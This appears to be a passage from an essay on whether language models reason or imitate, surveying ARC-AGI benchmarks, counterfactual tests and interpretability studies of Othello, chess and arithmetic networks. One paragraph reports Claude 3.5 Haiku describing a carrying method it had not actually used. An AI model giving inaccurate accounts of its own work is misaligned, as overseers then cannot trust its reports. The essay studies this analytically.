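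Gilestro's human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. By his account, printers had refused the poems because they didn't believe she had written them, and eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her before signing a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro thinks Jefferson was conceding her skill but denying that it showed talent. That reading is a little strained, because Jefferson also called the poems "below the dignity of criticism", which sounds like a judgement of their quality, even if a prejudiced one. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable to the wrong done to enslaved people.

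Gilestro's main modern target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Agency here means roughly the ability to carry out tasks successfully, which is much less than being a rational agent. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, Floridi holds that intelligence requires working with meanings and that language models work only with the formal structure of text, so they aren't intelligent. Gilestro objects that Floridi has made this conclusion true by definition, because nothing a model does could affect it.

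Gilestro's charge against Floridi depends on whether evidence could count against the premise that models work only with form. It is no fault that the conclusion follows from the premises, since this is true of any valid argument. Floridi seemed to treat the premise as open to evidence in 2023, when he cited models' failures at simple mathematics. According to Gilestro, models have since largely overcome these failures, and Floridi has changed his reasons but not his verdict. If Gilestro is right, the charge is fair. Floridi or a supporter could still answer it by describing what a network that worked with meanings would do differently, or what researchers would find inside it. Gilestro says he would then withdraw the charge.

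### When an answer has two explanations

Sceptics have a good reply to the comparison with Wheatley. She learned to write from books and teachers, as other poets did, so her education gave readers no special reason to doubt her ability. A language model's training does give such a reason. It rewards the model for matching what a person would have written, so the model's answers are likely to sound intelligent whether or not it reasons.

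Gilestro accepts that how a system was built is real evidence about whether it is intelligent. He imagines the same model, with the same behaviour and internal workings, arriving on an alien probe, and thinks many people would be readier to call it intelligent. They wouldn't necessarily be inconsistent, because they would know less about how it might have got its answers. He asks how much the way a system was built can outweigh once other evidence accumulates.

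Probability theory gives a rough answer. In Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | reasoning) / P(behaviour | imitation)

Suppose a sceptic puts the odds that a model reasons at 1 to 9, based on how it was built. The model then solves a famous riddle. A reasoner would solve it 90 per cent of the time, but so would an imitator that had read the answer, so the odds don't change. Now suppose someone alters the riddle so that the famous answer is wrong. A reasoner still succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but an imitator succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds by 9, which makes them even. Another success, on an altered riddle that has nothing in common with the first, makes them 9 to 1 in favour of reasoning. A few well-chosen tests can therefore outweigh the sceptic's initial doubts about how the model was built.

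If the sceptic says instead that the model lacks some essence that affects neither its behaviour nor its internal workings, the fraction is 1 for every possible observation, so no observation can change the odds. Gilestro uses this to explain what is wrong with claiming that a model lacks something undetectable, but he doesn't accuse every sceptic of doing so. Someone who thinks meaning requires a body, or a place in a community of speakers, can accept everything a model can do and still deny that it means what people mean.

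The calculation depends on the sceptic's estimate that an imitator would solve the altered riddle 10 per cent of the time. A claim of mimicry is testable only if the sceptic gives a figure like this, or at least says where an imitator would do worse. Gilestro adds that the sceptic must choose the test in advance, that its result must be measurable, and that passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. He suggests that people who think models are intelligent should likewise say which failures would lower their estimate.

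The errors we should expect from an imitator depend on how it is supposed to work. A model that has memorised solutions should do well on problems from its training text and much worse on equally hard ones written later. A model that joins fragments by their surface features should change its answers when the names in a problem change, and keep the familiar answer when a detail that affects the solution changes. A model in the octopus's position should fail at practical problems unlike any it has read about. Researchers who look inside an imitator should find many separate stored cases instead of the general procedure a reasoner would have.

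People also give the familiar answer to an altered riddle, especially when they are in a hurry. A fair test therefore gives people the same riddles, and the sceptic has to predict how much worse the model will do.

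## Behavioural tests that try to separate recall from reasoning

A test can separate recall from reasoning only if the two should lead to different answers. That rules out many of the best-known tests of AI, because a system that copied people well enough would pass them.

### A test that imitation can pass

Turing's imitation game has this problem. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each participant chat by text with a person and a computer program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. If the program were exactly as convincing as the people, participants would pick it half the time.

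| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

This result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat, but weak evidence about reasoning. Participants picked it as the human almost three times as often as they picked the real person, so they were presumably judging by manner, which training on human text teaches best. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, which is far more capable. The result also depends partly on the character the researchers told the model to play, because a chat model normally writes like a helpful assistant, which easily gives it away.

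### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A better test takes a task that models do well and changes one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with two-digit addition, which GPT-3 could already do almost perfectly in ordinary base 10. The researchers asked for sums in base 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so "10" means nine. To add 35 and 47 in base 9, we first add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The last digit is therefore 3, and the 1 carries over to make 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83. A system that had memorised ordinary sums would answer 82.

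The researchers also checked that a model understood the notation by asking it to count (in base 9, the number after 28 is 30), since a wrong sum might otherwise only mean that the model had misinterpreted the question. They chose two bases that are common in writing about computers (8 and 16) and two that are rare (9 and 11). Base 8 is hardly easier than base 9, so a model that did much better in base 8 would probably be relying on examples in its training text. The paper cites earlier work by Razeghi and colleagues, which found a similar pattern in ordinary arithmetic, where models did better with numbers that appeared more often in their training text.

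The models could do some of the altered tasks but were consistently worse at them than at the familiar versions. In 2024, researchers at Apple found much the same with school word problems in a test called *GSM-Symbolic*. Scores fell when the researchers changed the numbers, and fell further when they added a remark irrelevant to the answer.

These results fit neither pure recall, which should fail on every sum where the bases give different answers, nor a fully general procedure, which should be almost as accurate in base 9 as in base 10. But people who have spent their lives adding in base 10 would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish a machine from a person. The kind of mistake is more informative, because answering 82 suggests recall, while 84 looks more like a slip in the calculation.

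The models in these studies have long since been replaced, and the 2023 study came before reasoning models. Researchers later gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made harder step by step.

### Puzzles that get longer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N discs, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The same procedure works at every size, so a system that has learned the procedure ought to manage bigger stacks than it has seen.

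Apple researchers used this and similar puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Reasoning models solved the small versions, but their accuracy collapsed on versions beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning, rather than more, on puzzles that were too hard for them. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps, even when they didn't have to discover them.

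One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that longer answers leave more room for error. If an answer has T tokens and each is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, even 99.99 per cent accuracy per token gives a perfect answer only about 37 per cent of the time. The same formula applies to moves. A model that knows the procedure perfectly but makes a mistake on 1 per cent of moves, and never corrects it, would complete n moves without error with probability 0.99ⁿ.

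| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The model is no worse at any single move of the larger puzzle, even though the result looks like a collapse. A person writing out 511 moves by hand would probably lose their place too. The calculation slightly underestimates the chance of success, because a model may correct a mistake.

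Slips can't explain the results for River Crossing, in which several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Critics found that the Apple researchers had included unsolvable puzzles and counted them as failures, since a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across. The researchers replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. A model with the right method that got 1 per cent of moves wrong would still complete all 11 about 90 per cent of the time.

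*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test using only solvable river-crossing puzzles and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs. This does not completely refute Apple's findings, because the puzzles with that many pairs are simple. By the paper's own rule for which puzzles are solvable, they need a boat that holds at least four people. Two pairs can then cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without anyone leaving their partner. A hundred pairs take 197 trips this way. Three pairs with a boat for two is a harder problem, because some partners have to separate. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in both studies. The 2025 study also found that models still had trouble with about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could give the solution in stages.

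The strongest sign of recall in Apple's work is a comparison between Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi. Checker Jumping, in which players swap two sets of counters along a row, needs fewer moves but is less well known, and the models failed at it sooner. If length were the only problem, they should have failed at it later. However, Checker Jumping may be harder to plan, and two puzzles can differ in too many ways for this comparison to be strong evidence.

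### Intelligence as learning quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid familiar tasks altogether. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he proposed that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition measures how well an agent does across many environments. By Chollet's definition, someone who plays a decent game of chess after an afternoon of practice may show more intelligence than a program that plays better after millions of games.

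To measure this, he created a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but a single row is enough to show the idea.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, blank, blank, blue | blue, blue, blank, blank, blank |
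| Example 2 | red, blank, green, green, green | blank, blank, red, red, red |
| Test | green, blank, blank, yellow, yellow | ? |

After the first example, the rule might be that red turns blue and blue disappears, or that whatever is on the left takes the colour of whatever is on the right. The second example rules out both. A rule that fits both examples is that the longer block takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears, so the answer is three blanks followed by two greens. A solver who has never seen this rule can find it from two examples, and knowing thousands of facts about the world would not help.

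The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and keeps the puzzles used for official scores private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. Machines caught up slowly, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent, using networks that trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

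Language models that answered immediately did badly, and according to the paper the latest ones still did in March 2026. Reasoning models did better, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. The foundation attributes the progress to reasoning at the time of the test, since years of larger networks and more training text had improved results little. This supports the sceptics about models that answer immediately but counts against them about reasoning models.

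ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but combined more rules in each puzzle, so people took about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* had reported o3's high score on the older puzzles. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3 per cent on the new ones. By December 2025, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent.

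### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, the solver plays simple video games on a 64 by 64 grid. It has a few keys, and in some games it can also click on a cell. It isn't told what the controls do or how to win, so it must find out by experimenting, then use what it has learned on later levels. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

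The score depends on how many actions the solver takes compared with people. Thinking is free. For each level,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap for solvers that do much better than people. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, it gets 25 per cent, and if it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

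When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. A model could get that score by finishing the easy opening level of every game with nearly four times as many actions as people take, and failing every other level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) contrasted such scores with 100 per cent for humans. However, ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The 100 per cent therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though the average person can't solve them all.

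Models improved very quickly over the next eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about three times as high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

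The May score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) gives the November scores on the standard setup in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### Why the setup matters so much

The two columns differ mainly in what a model retains between actions. In the standard setup, it loses its private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it writes. With the developer's features switched on, the reasoning carries over to the next action, and software condenses the record when it gets too long.

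OpenAI argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. No leading model had got past the first level of one game on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the features on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

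ARC Prize is right about comparing companies, but the second column seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. Forgetting therefore accounts for much of the low score in July. The score was poor evidence of imitation, but even three times 7.8 per cent was far below what people could do.

Before the launch, researchers who had seen three of the public games built software specially to help models play these games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. With software from a group at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Some of the reasoning behind the high score evidently came from the people who wrote the software. OpenAI's memory features contain no advice about puzzle games, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

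*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 with a freely available model, limited hardware and no internet access. The system did no training on the test games. But Frieder attributes the scores to a long list of design and training choices, many made for this competition, so the scores partly measure the designer's skill.

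Very limited programs can also solve some of the puzzles, which involve finding a rule from a few examples. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they wrote that searches for short rules without a neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds each. A high score is therefore much more impressive from a general-purpose model than from a system built for the test.

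### What a model can learn by practising

Practice is harder to detect than special software. Because the puzzles are private, a model can't have memorised their answers unless they leaked. But a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that worked. Almost every private puzzle would then resemble one the model had practised on. The model would have the skill, but by Chollet's definition it would have shown little intelligence in acquiring it.

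The foundation suspects that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had clearly seen a lot of ARC material, but it might have been able to solve the puzzles without it.

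For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones. It also compared games with each other, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. These precautions make practice less useful, but they don't show what a company trained its models on after the public games came out. The rise from under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent in about four months is consistent with either a broad improvement in reasoning or a lot of practice at games of this kind.

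GPT-6 Astra's play gives some reason to think it was learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were and what it planned to do. When testers let it write code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Richens's theorem left open whether a competent agent uses its world model, and here Astra wrote one down, tested it and used it to plan.

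A system that could only recall would be unlikely to write down rules and check them in an unfamiliar game. A system that had practised on thousands of other games might have learned to do this as a general habit, but people would call that habit part of reasoning too.

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they eventually won, and it said afterwards that the prediction was wrong. Because the sceptical prediction came before the result, this is a fair test and the kind of evidence Gilestro asks for. ARC Prize still doesn't call GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, since the games are small, follow fixed rules and always have a definite way to win.

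The measure also leaves out most of the resources used in learning, including money and training. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, whereas the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses. The score shows that the model needs little experience of a new game, which is a large part of what Chollet meant, but it doesn't show how much experience of other things the model needed first.

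ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about convergence than its description might suggest. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and a player does have to work out what winning involves, but the standard instructions give the model the goal of winning. A high score therefore shows that a model can discover and pursue a goal inside a game when asked to, but not whether it has goals without being asked.

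The best way to check whether practice explains a model's scores is to test it on a new kind of task. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Even allowing for the memory problem, much of its skill with static puzzles did not carry over. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. If the models that now score close to 100 per cent start near zero again, practice will seem to explain much of their present scores. If they do well before developers have had time to train on similar tasks, that explanation will be much less plausible.

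## What is found inside trained networks

A high score on an unfamiliar game could come from reasoning or from long practice at similar games, and the network's behavior alone may not show which. Researchers can also look inside the network. It processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can record all of these numbers, whereas they can't record all the activity in a crow's or a person's brain. But training doesn't label the numbers, so researchers have to work out what they mean.

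One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations until the probe gives a different reading, then run the rest of the network and see whether its output changes to match.

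### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have flipped many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one. The training data described neither the rules nor the board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before.

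Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02 per cent.

A probe could read the state of each square from the trained network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on what the network had learned in training. The researchers then edited the activations to change the colour of one disc and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves included.

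The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 mistakes. A network that matched the current game to similar games in its training data would have had no similar games to use for these boards.

The probe in this study was fairly complicated, and simpler ones had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had been trained to read the wrong distinction. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, reads "black" and "white" poorly but reads "mine" and "yours" with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so using "mine" and "yours" lets it apply the same rules every time.

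Reading the board from a network is a fairly weak test, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can do it even when an Othello network has a single layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, late in a game, the larger network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, so the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. With few empty squares left, a method that needs less computation may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it apparently uses more than one method at once.

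### Chess, and skill that a network doesn't show

The same techniques had worked poorly on a network trained on Othello games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that its training set of about 130,000 games was too small, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

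A linear probe identified the contents of each square from the network's activations with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The deletion raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent. Before the deletion, the illegal moves were typically attempts to move the missing piece.

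The network also estimated how good the players were, since strong and weak players make different moves. Karvonen found the direction in the activations that corresponded to skill and shifted the activations along it. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. This is probably because a game with so many random moves looks like one between bad players, and the network had been continuing it as bad players would. The result supports the view that a language model can be more capable than the character it imitates.

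Predicting human moves doesn't obviously require planning, so a network built to win is a better place to look for it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This partly supports an earlier prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that a chess network would plausibly learn something like search. The support is only partial because search involves comparing many lines of play, which is more than representing one good line.

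### Addition on a circle

Othello-GPT's board shows what information the network has, but not how the network computes it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out almost the whole procedure that a network uses for a much simpler task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network added numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113 as a clock does at 12, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

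The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and checks the result against every possible answer. For the sum of a and b, the score of an answer c is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the network studied most closely. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so all five terms are 1 for the right answer, giving a total of 5. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998, but its total over all five terms is only about 1.4.

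The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. The training data contained sums and answers but no trigonometry, so the network can't have copied this method from people.

Early in training, the network had memorised the sums it was shown and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of them right. The rotation method had been developing gradually, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. The switch to calculation required a penalty on large internal numbers, which discourages memorising thousands of separate answers. So a network can move from recall to calculation, and its ability can improve suddenly even when the underlying algorithm developed gradually.

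### Many small rules

Othello-GPT seems to work out its board much less tidily. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one of its neurons treats B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to those four neighbouring squares, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. In one of the later layers, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose rules concerned a particular line of discs. Outside the centre of the board, when that line made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore affect the network's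 predictions in the way their rules suggest, but the effect is small, which means that the network also relies heavily on other mechanisms.

Othello-GPT's design may largely force it to use a patchwork of local rules. A person can follow a game by updating the board after each move, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out that a network of this kind would need as many layers as the game has moves to do that. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. Such a patchwork may simply be a good way to reconstruct the board in eight steps, but it is still fairly close to the hybrid machine that Block imagined, which combines stored fragments with tricks.

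### Good directions from a bad map

A nearly perfect record of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, where players keep going until the board is full, a program could choose columns at random, with no information about the board, and more than 99 per cent of its moves would be legal because columns are hardly ever full.

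Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for a stricter test. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place, and different continuations after two routes that lead to different places. The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 junctions. At least 96 per cent of the routes each network produced were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

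| Training routes | Probe reads the current junction | Same place, same continuations | Different places, different continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect score in the last two columns is 1. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three networks had a good map. The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of the best network, which was trained on random trips. That map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others on flyovers. Occasional errors can't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map.

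The flaws mattered once the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's next turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. Almost all routes from the network trained on random trips remained valid despite the detours.

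The pattern was the same in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the stricter tests and one trained on championship games failed them. People choose sensible moves and routes, so records of their choices leave out most of what could happen. Karvonen's chess network did learn an internal representation of the board that could be edited, and it learned this from human games, so human data can work if there is enough of it. But most text is also a record of people doing sensible things, and a language model might represent common situations well and everything else poorly.

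### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later found the law of force behind them, which also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could make the same advance. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

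They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Other samples gave different formulas, all of them nonsense. A much simpler method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law every time.

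The researchers found something similar when they trained Othello networks further to output the board. Even when a network output the wrong board, the legal moves on it were often the same as on the real board. The networks had kept little more information about the board than their original task required. This is what one would expect from Nayebi's point that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

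*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure with planets to the set-up. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to stop small errors building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When the network could use 100 positions, a probe of its internal state could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the probe could recover the force almost perfectly.

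This doesn't overturn the original result. Reading a force from the activations is easier than getting a network to apply Newton's law to a new task, and Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's method by choosing what input the network received. But their work changes what the failure means. A network that fits ellipses has done more than imitate its data, because it has found a compact description of them, much as Kepler did. It also predicted orbits better than the network that computed forces.

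### Mixed methods in large language models

Large language models are far harder to analyse, and the findings so far look more like Othello-GPT than like the addition network. Vafa and colleagues compare their results with those of Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some components estimated the size of the answer, others worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it imitated the explanations people write and described carrying the one, although it had used a different method.

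Lindsey's team also found planning on a small scale. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations already represented a possible last word, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word. The planning was limited to the poem, so it is little evidence about whether the model has lasting aims.

A large model can also answer correctly without having a coherent internal picture of the problem. GPT-4 solved every one of Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles in 2024. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating plans, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. In a later study, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly filled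 in the missing values badly. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, but better answers alone wouldn't show that the newer models' internal pictures are coherent, because the taxi networks gave excellent directions despite their incoherent maps.

### Whether networks come to represent things alike

Huh and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different data and training objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and that larger networks and more varied data and tasks drive this convergence. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world.

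Two networks may use quite different numbers for the same thing, so researchers compare which items each network places close together. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with captions. Researchers find the ten photographs that an image network places nearest to a photograph of a beach, and the ten captions that a language network places nearest to the beach photograph's caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the score for that item is 0.3, whereas unrelated networks would score about 0.01. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses this measure and also describes a more demanding test called model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and see whether the combination works.

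Critics question what such scores show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarity may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows. It recommends looking at what networks can do with their representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to inferring from similarity that representations are converging on reality. It argues that they can't converge on the statistical structure of the world because that structure is not itself a representation. This objection seems to be mostly about wording, since maps of a coastline become more alike as they become more accurate, even though the coastline isn't a map.

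It is hard to tell whether networks form similar representations because they model the same world or because they learn from the same human descriptions of it. The second explanation is a serious possibility for image and language networks, because people wrote the text, chose what to photograph, and mentioned in the captions what they found worth noticing. Mazeika and colleagues suspected a similar cause when they found that language models' preferences were becoming more alike. Brain scans may not show which explanation is right either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if networks are converging on a shared model of the world, larger and more capable models should resemble human brain activity more closely. But we would expect the same result if the models had learned from human writing how people see things.

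Small networks provide cleaner cases. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that their representations of the board were highly similar. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on numbers shown only as pictures learned clock addition by combining trigonometric functions, much as Nanda and Chan's network did. The two networks differed in design and in the kind of data they were trained on, so the resemblance presumably comes from the arithmetic.

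Even for this task, networks don't always learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms, but argues that these mechanisms share one abstract algorithm. How much convergence there is therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes the circuits. None of this is convergence on rational agency, since two networks can both represent wolves as similar to dogs without having any preferences.

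### Which claims of mimicry remain

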